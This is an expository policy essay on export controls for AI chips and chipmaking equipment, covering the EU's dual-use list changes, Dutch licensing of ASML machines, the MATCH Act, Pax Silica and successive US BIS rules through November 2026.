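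The Commission may change the EU's dual-use list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted, for instance in the international export control regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement." The Commission relied on that declaration to add items that Wassenaar itself had never approved. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) reports that people call this "Wassenaar minus one." Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

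The new entries took effect in November 2025 and covered quantum computers, lithography equipment and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. An H100 has more than twice that. A second group followed on 20 November 2026, after the member states accepted more commitments that April. It extends the controls to data-center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's most advanced silicon. This threshold covers small, efficient chips that a limit on TPP alone would miss and that a buyer could connect in large numbers. The second group also covers several tools for EUV lithography, such as equipment that inspects the patterned masks for defects.

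Britain adopted similar entries in December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Norway isn't in the EU but keeps its list aligned with the EU's, so it will probably follow the 2026 changes, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI and semiconductors. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* (2025) lists countries including Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, none of which belongs to Wassenaar.

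These routes distribute power differently:

| | Who adds an item | Who decides on a sale | Who can block an addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wassenaar | All 42 members together | The exporting country | Any member |
| US rule of 2024 | The United States, in step with allies | The United States, unless the destination has equivalent controls | No other country |
| EU additions since 2025 | The Commission, after the member states commit themselves | The exporting member state | Member states by withholding their commitment; the European Parliament or the Council by objecting |

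The EU's route keeps more of Wassenaar's character than the American one, because national authorities still grant the licences. But it moves some influence to Brussels, which matters to EU governments. SIPRI reports that states that feared losing national oversight resisted some of the Commission's other 2025 proposals, on trade in military equipment.

### How well the model fits AI hardware

Wassenaar has lasted thirty years without anyone gaining the power to decide for its members. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle it or the other export control regimes, even with two members at war. Governments that disagree with one another can still use its technical lists, because adopting a shared definition of a laser or a computer doesn't commit them to the same foreign policy.

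The Wassenaar Arrangement would be much too weak on its own to safeguard against a catastrophe. Its founders wanted to prevent destabilizing build-ups of conventional arms, and occasional undercutting is tolerable for that purpose because one extra shipment of machine tools rarely decides a war. But if a few thousand AI chips were enough to build a catastrophic system, one permissive member could export them despite the caution of the other 41, and the rules would only require it to notify the others.

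A member's refusal to export an item matters more when few other members can supply it. Many countries make industrial lasers, so a buyer refused by Germany may simply order from another country. South Korea and the United States could withhold nearly all high-bandwidth memory without waiting for the other forty members. If the Netherlands refuses to license new EUV machines, no other country can supply them, since only ASML makes them. Concentrated supply can thus partly substitute for an enforcement body. It also makes the shared list less important than the choices of the few governments that license the suppliers.

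## ASML's lithography machines and the states that license them

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Chinese factories therefore print their most advanced chips with older machines, slowly and with many defects. ASML makes most of those older machines too, and the United States has pressed the Dutch to withhold more and more of them.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

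A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest line that it can print in one pass has a width of roughly

width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can gather. The factor k depends on the printing process, and engineers rarely get it much below 0.3. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. The most capable of these, immersion machines, have a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.3, their finest line is about 43 nanometers wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and ASML's standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so at the same k their finest line is about 12 nanometers wide.

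A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer lines by splitting a pattern among several masks and exposing the wafer several times. Each extra pass costs money and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40 percent of advanced chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

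EUV light is hard to produce and steer. Inside the machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns each one into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The plasma also sprays tin onto the nearest mirror, so hydrogen flows through the machine to keep the mirror clean. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors.

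An EUV machine needs a powerful light source to print enough wafers an hour to be worth buying. Early models in ASML's main EUV series had sources of 125 to 150 watts, far too weak for mass production. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which relays reporting by Tom's Hardware.

ASML depends on a few specialists for the hardest parts. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML has owned since 2013, makes the light source. Zeiss sells its lithography lenses only to ASML, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). A new competitor would need substitutes for all of these suppliers at once, and would then have to make the parts work together for thousands of hours. Nikon and Canon of Japan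 still make DUV machines but gave up on EUV.

### How the Dutch came to license the machines

In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The United States had no legal power to stop the sale because the machine contained too few American parts. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence then lapsed. These details come from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that praises Trump's handling of the case.

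In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The rules bound American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell much of their equipment to China. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal in January 2023, according to TechHQ's *Chip war*. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July.

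The Dutch government began to require export licences for the most advanced DUV machines on 1 September 2023. It called the measure "country-neutral" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023), although the measure followed an American request to limit sales to China. The rule covers exports to every country outside the EU, and officials judge each application separately. The government extended it to more DUV machines on 7 September 2024 and, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), to some measuring and inspection equipment on 1 April 2025.

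Chinese firms bought heavily while they still could. They accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

### The foreign direct product rule

American export law can cover goods made abroad as well as those made in the United States. Under one test, it normally covers a foreign product bound for China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the product's value. A $100 million Dutch machine containing $20 million of such parts falls below that threshold, as the EUV machine did in 2019.

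The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, even if they contain no American parts. It can apply if the maker used American software or technology, or if major equipment in the factory is a product of that technology. A firm that breaks the rule risks fines and the loss of the American tools, parts and software it needs to operate.

In May 2020 the Trump administration applied the rule to chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC made those chips in Taiwan, partly with American machines. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, but TSMC stopped accepting its orders and ended shipments that September. Taiwan's government had not prohibited the sales, and it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own list of restricted buyers five years later.

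The United States applied the content test to ASML in October 2023, when it reduced the permitted share of American content to zero for two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were going to advanced chip factories in China. The rule exempted countries with their own controls on the same machines. In September 2024 the Dutch adopted the control Washington wanted by expanding their licensing, which returned authority over both models to the Dutch government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

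In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls, but an American regulator can withdraw the exemption.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make that threat automatic. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in April 2026. The original bill would have banned all exports of DUV lithography machines to China and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

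A House committee approved a revised version that month. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give American officials 90 days to list the tools that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Allies would have 240 days from enactment to restrict sales of those tools to China and the sale or servicing of any equipment for those factories.

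If an ally fell short, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that ally's exports. The controls could cover any machine containing controlled American content or a chip presumably made using American technology. Almost every modern machine would meet this definition. The department could lift the controls for an ally that complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

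The bill's stated reasons are that AI is changing the military balance of power and that China should not use allied tools to catch up. The bill also protects American business. Officials could delay the deadline once, by up to 60 days, but only if the delay did not harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied ones. Neither aim has much to do with preventing an AI catastrophe, and the bill would not limit what American companies could train.

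The Dutch foreign ministry called the US MATCH Act's reach over foreign firms "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill. But according to unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

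The revised bill would require ASML's staff to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier drafts would have banned that servicing. A sales ban doesn't affect the machines China already has, but a factory that cannot get maintenance eventually stops. A halt could also stall a large part of the world's chip production, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). A lithography veteran told the Hindustan Times that if ASML's engineers left, a Chinese lithography firm could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

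### Is this hidden centralization?

A handful of governments decide which countries can make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan license the machines, and the United States claims authority over both countries' exports. Governments without a chip industry have no say in these decisions, and nowhere to appeal if they suspect that this power serves commercial interests. A treaty body would at least give them representation.

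Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, explains this arrangement with two ideas from political science. Structural power is Susan Strange's term for the ability to set the framework in which others must act, often without giving an order. Weaponized interdependence is Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for states using their control of network hubs to watch or cut off others. Ereli puts the United States and China at the top of a hierarchy. Below them are countries such as India, Britain and the Gulf states, which have money and ambition but cannot make the most important parts. Most countries neither produce nor stockpile compute. A country in the middle can secure chips by aligning with Washington, but this makes it more dependent on American policy later.

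Export licences explain only part of this inequality. Ereli attributes the position of the poorest countries mainly to unreliable electricity, weak internet connections, and shortages of capital and skilled workers. These countries would still lack chip factories even if the Dutch government approved every sale. The licences matter more to them in the long run, because a country that overcomes these obstacles would still need a foreign government's approval to buy the machines.

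The allies' freedom to decide is also in doubt. The Dutch blocked the 2019 sale after American pressure, and Taiwan's largest company dropped Huawei because of an American rule. According to Links' *Pax Silica*, an article in a socialist journal, similar pressure led Japan to sign a 1986 semiconductor agreement with price controls. Japan's market share fell from 75 to 20 percent between 1987 and 2001, though competition from South Korea also contributed to that fall.

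However, several of these governments could stop production and use that power against one another. Dutch licensing covers every destination outside the EU, so the Netherlands could legally withhold machines from a factory in Arizona. It has never done so. The United States could respond by withholding the light sources that Cymer makes in San Diego.

American power over its allies is also mainly a power to block sales. The United States can turn a Dutch approval into a refusal by threatening ASML's access to American parts, but it has no comparable legal tool for making ASML build a machine or making TSMC accept a customer. A power only to block is safer than a power to compel, but American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so every refusal to China widens the American lead.

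The main disagreement is over whether allies consent freely. If they only ever did what Washington wanted, their vetoes would be a formality. ASML sold China hundreds of DUV machines while American officials pushed for tighter limits, which suggests that allies have had some real freedom. That freedom has also made strict control harder, because SMIC now uses DUV machines to make AI chips for Huawei. The MATCH Act would reduce this gap in control by leaving the Dutch free to refuse a sale but not to approve one that Washington opposed.

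Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that American policy has swung between restricting chips and using them as bargaining tools, so allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around it. It argues that controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, and recommends a system in which no single actor controls every layer. On this view, control would be more durable as well as less centralized if allies depended less on the United States.

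### Pax Silica

The United States is also organizing its partners through Pax Silica, the declaration on AI supply chains that it launched in December 2025. The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel and Singapore. After a second summit in June 2026, the declaration had 24 signatories. It doesn't appear to bind them as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

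The Dutch attended the launch but waited until June to sign, alongside the European Commission, because they wanted to act with their European partners. Their trade minister signed during a trip to Washington mainly meant to argue against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that he hoped being a reliable partner would persuade Congress that existing Dutch restrictions were enough. Congress still went ahead with the bill.

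Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, attended the June summit as a non-signatory, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). It supports the declaration through a separate joint statement with the United States, issued by the offices that stand in for their embassies. Few governments recognize Taiwan as a state, so it has less chance than the Netherlands to bargain as part of a group.

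On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed. The signatories agreed to safeguard technologies that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage". They also planned five working groups, including one on cooperation across the AI supply chain. Economic leverage is a much broader concern than catastrophic risk, and it could justify withholding almost any useful technology from a competitor.

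The group includes some poorer countries. The Philippines joined in April 2026 and expects a semiconductor production hub on the island of Luzon. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. has defended the project on the grounds that it would bring jobs, investment and training. Critics fear that it will use up natural resources and displace Indigenous people, and a senator has called for an inquiry, according to *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026). Membership gives the Philippines a chance to attract factories, but it doesn't give the country a say over who may buy an ASML machine.

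American officials deny that Pax Silica is meant to keep China out of a supply chain, while Links calls it an instrument of American domination. Pax Silica has no power to license or punish, so for now it does little to centralize power. The United States could still come to use its working groups to settle common rules with partners that depend on American chips.

### What China can make without EUV

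The Dutch refusal has slowed China's chipmakers without stopping them. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor on DUV machines. It may not get much further with the same equipment, as David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times: "They are not able to shrink any more." The Kirin 9030 Pro, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes, was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. It performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose view Kwang and Lee cite in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

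Phones need small, efficient chips, but an AI developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. For that developer, a low yield means higher costs and fewer chips. The 340 or more DUV machines already in China could keep producing chips for years if the factories can maintain them.

Huawei is also trying to get more out of older equipment. Its newest phone chips use a technique called Logic Folding, which shortens signal paths and packs transistors more densely. The company expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). This is Huawei's own target, and density alone doesn't determine a chip's speed, reliability or cost.

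Chinese firms have also started to replace ASML's older machines. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which were moving toward limited commercial use. Stanciuc, citing the Financial Times, writes that Huawei funds several of the suppliers and pushes SMIC to use their tools. However, the flagship machine contains Zeiss lenses, so it still depends on the West. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers had more than 25 percent of their home market in 2026, up from less than 10 percent in 2021, according to the Hindustan Times.

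Tighter limits would probably speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools, because Chinese factories would have to buy local tools and help their makers fix the faults. They would also reduce ASML's revenue. China provided 19 percent of it in the first nine months of 2026, and those sales help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead.

EUV is much harder to replace. In October 2026 Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date. That month the startup Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source that it claims produces over 15 watts. It did not switch the source on at the exhibition, and outsiders have not confirmed its claims. Langdao appears to have measured the power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures its 250 watts after the first mirror has gathered the light, so the gap is probably wider than the difference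 between the two figures. The research firm TrendForce thinks Langdao needs another three to five years to commercialize the source, according to The Vanguard USA.

A second company, EUVIC Optics, has raised about $7 million and claims to have built China's first engineering prototype of such a source. Its chief executive says the prototype is already good enough for finding defects in chips and developing light-sensitive coatings, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Both tasks need far less light than mass production.

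In the most serious report, Reuters said in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a complete EUV prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Its unnamed sources said that the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team could need less time because it has an existing design to copy, but it also has to find replacements for the parts that Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer make.

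## American controls on AI chips since 2022

Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips for the country's AI developers, so the developers want Nvidia's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decides which of Nvidia's chips they may buy. It has changed its rules several times since 2022.

### Limits on single chips

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to send China any chip with both a TPP of at least 4,800, a little below that of Nvidia's A100, and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because a large training run divides one model among thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. The rule also covered computers containing such chips and goods for Chinese supercomputers,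 as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. Through the foreign direct product rule, it applied to chips made in Taiwan.

A chip below either limit needed no licence. Nvidia soon offered its Chinese customers the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

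BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing interconnect speed with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence whatever their interconnect speed. Chips with a lower TPP needed one if their performance density was high, as they now do in the EU. Exporters also had to notify BIS before selling some chips just under the limits.

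The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through them. It also applied the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms need to build their own AI chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended controls beyond the particular countries targeted by earlier rules, limiting how many AI chips most of the world could buy.

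The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan and South Korea, could buy freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. More than a hundred others, including Poland and Israel, faced caps, which for most were roughly 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs did not count toward the cap, according to TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*.

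Large cloud companies could earn a status that let them build data centers in capped countries without a licence for each shipment. An American company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. The rule also required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Part of the reason was that Chinese companies were renting chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded that month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-center capacity within a few years. Meta had about that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel said much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

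The rule came closer than any other American rule to the allocation of compute that Sastry and colleagues had described a year earlier. It would have given the US government a say in the AI capacity of more than a hundred countries, most of which it did not regard as enemies. The European Commission complained that the rule would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that it had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on American suppliers. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports both objections.

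The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it and promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. Meanwhile, the rule remained in the regulations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), GAO found in May 2026 that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so it could not formally take effect until it was submitted to Congress.

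The older controls stayed in force, which confused some exporters. BIS confirmed in guidance that sellers still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

### Selling the H20 and the H200

After the 2023 rule Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,370 was just below one of the new limits, but it had fast memory, which makes a chip good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which stopped its sale. That July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

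In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as an H100 and faster memory, with the government taking 25 percent this time. The following month BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of 20,919.

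| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 16,000 | Presumption of denial from October 2022; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H800 | 16,000, with slower interconnect | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025; from August 2025, 15 percent of revenue for the US government |
| H200 | 16,000, with faster memory | Case-by-case review since January 2026; 25 percent for the US government |

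Within nine months, the administration went from stopping sales of the H20 to licensing a chip with more than six times its total processing performance. No new finding about the danger of either chip explains the change. The revenue share also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which would be an odd incentive for a safety regulator.

The January 2026 rule limits a chip's sales to China to half of its sales in the United States, measured in TPP. If American customers bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy 200,000. A single owner of those 200,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks, at the working rate used earlier for the H100. The cap protects the American lead, but it rises with American purchases, so it puts no fixed limit on what China can train.

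Chinese demand has been less certain than American policymakers assumed. Chinese authorities discouraged companies there from buying the H20. By mid-2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to a Reuters report cited in Hoodline's *Feds Move to Choke Off Nvidia China Chip Workarounds* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

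On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule meant mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. It took effect three days later.

The central provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the seller knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of the more than twenty countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

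If a data center operator in Norway orders servers and plans to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the seller now needs a licence, even though Norway is not on any restricted list. If the operator finds the Chinese customer only after delivery, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the operator needs the licence itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

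Computing power also counts toward the limit when an intermediary uses it for a Chinese company, for example if a Norwegian firm rents the chips to train the company's model. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so splitting the work among several buildings that operate as one system doesn't avoid the limit. A data center that already serves Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence.

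Sellers must collect a data center's own checks on its clients, including who owns or controls those clients. If the data center won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

BIS exempts computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

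Exports of advanced AI chips now also need a licence, whoever the user is, if they go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates usually need a licence too, but BIS presumes approval, and some named companies need none, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

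The document also tightens the rules for foundries. A foundry in any country now needs a licence to deliver a data-center AI chip covered by US rules, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

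The November rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. Most countries no longer face a cap, but BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in its trade with third countries.

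BIS may not have the authority for all of this. It used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that BIS's authority for parts of the November rule is unclear, so a court might strike some of them down.

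BIS also claims that one restriction on renting chips dates from October 2023. A rule issued that month required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS says those words always covered a data center abroad where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It says companies that read the rule differently should now report their own violations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about BIS's claim, because Chinese companies had rented chips across Southeast Asia for years, apparently within the law as BIS enforced it.

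### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit of 12 million. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $19 million. They would draw just under one megawatt, not counting storage, networking and cooling. Among newer chips, 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed the limit, as would four racks of its GB300 servers.

At 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip, 750 H100s supply 2.25 × 10^17 FLOP a second:

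- A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 4.4 million seconds, or some 50 days.
- A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about 14 years.

A Chinese company that rents just under the limit therefore can't train a model at the 10^26 FLOP scale in any useful time, but it can train smaller ones. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's main training run, which a cluster of 750 H100s could supply in a little over five months. The same cluster could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2 took, in about five days, so the rule doesn't prevent companies from training small specialized models of that kind.

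A company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Using them all for one model would probably make the operators' data centers linked under the rule, but using them for separate models might not. Each operator would see only its own share, so BIS would have to detect the combined rentals.

The largest gap is in the United States itself. Chips in an American data center have not been exported, so the November rule, as written, does not prevent a Chinese company from renting them there. American authorities can inspect such a data center and order it to stop renting to the company, which they cannot do in Malaysia, but someone still has to ask who is renting the chips.

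### Enforcement and the Megaspeed investigation

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. A widely cited 2025 estimate by CNAS put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because CNAS had to rely on public evidence, such as press reports of particular deals. If the median is right and the chips were as fast as H100s, a single owner of all of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks. Smuggling on that scale would matter far more than a cluster just below the new rental limit.

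BIS is small for its task. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to oversee AI chips and every other dual-use product that the United States controls. Between Trump's return to office and November 2026, prosecutors charged 17 people in six cases, alleging that they smuggled semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The Commerce Department claims that penalties for export violations have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration.

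The best-known open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarizes the Commerce and Justice Departments' joint statement of November 2026 on their investigation. Commerce opened the case in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

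In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation. The statement announced no charges against the company or its executives, and officials have not confirmed that any of its chips went to China.

American officials disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and several others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans generally need a licence to supply. He said the decision belonged to Commerce, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. In a letter, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice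 Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. BIS released the November rule the day after her letter and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

An inspection in Singapore has limits similar to those of the supercomputer visits of the 1990s. Inspectors cannot tell whose model the chips are training or where the chips will be a month later. Built-in location checks could reveal a later move, but the November rule relies on companies' records.

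### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have made advanced chips harder and more expensive for Chinese developers to get. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money. The rental of computing power in Malaysia is further evidence, because Chinese companies would have had less reason to seek it if they could have bought the same chips at home. Cantwell's letter cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Supporters of the controls see such training as a reason to close the remaining gaps.

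Critics think the controls will lose the United States its market and strengthen China's industry. Dealbreaker's *White House Tries to Tighten AI Export Controls Amidst Industry Outrage* (2025) quotes Ken Glueck, an executive at the American software and cloud company Oracle, who predicted that the Diffusion Rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80 percent and "hand it to the Chinese". The article compares the danger to what happened with drones, where Chinese makers arguably took the world market after the United States limited its own exports. Oracle and Nvidia had sales to lose, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. A Chinese developer that cannot rely on Nvidia has a reason to buy Huawei's weaker chips, and those orders help fund Huawei's next designs.

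American officials seem to take this risk seriously. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The December 2024 controls aimed to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

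The effect of the controls is hard to separate from what China would have done anyway, because its government was already spending heavily on domestic chips before 2022. American policy has also been too erratic to be a clean test, since Chinese firms could buy H800s for a year and rent H100s for longer. DeepSeek's V3 shows that a Chinese developer could train a strong model on chips that the first rule allowed, but it provides little evidence of what Chinese developers could do under a control without those gaps.

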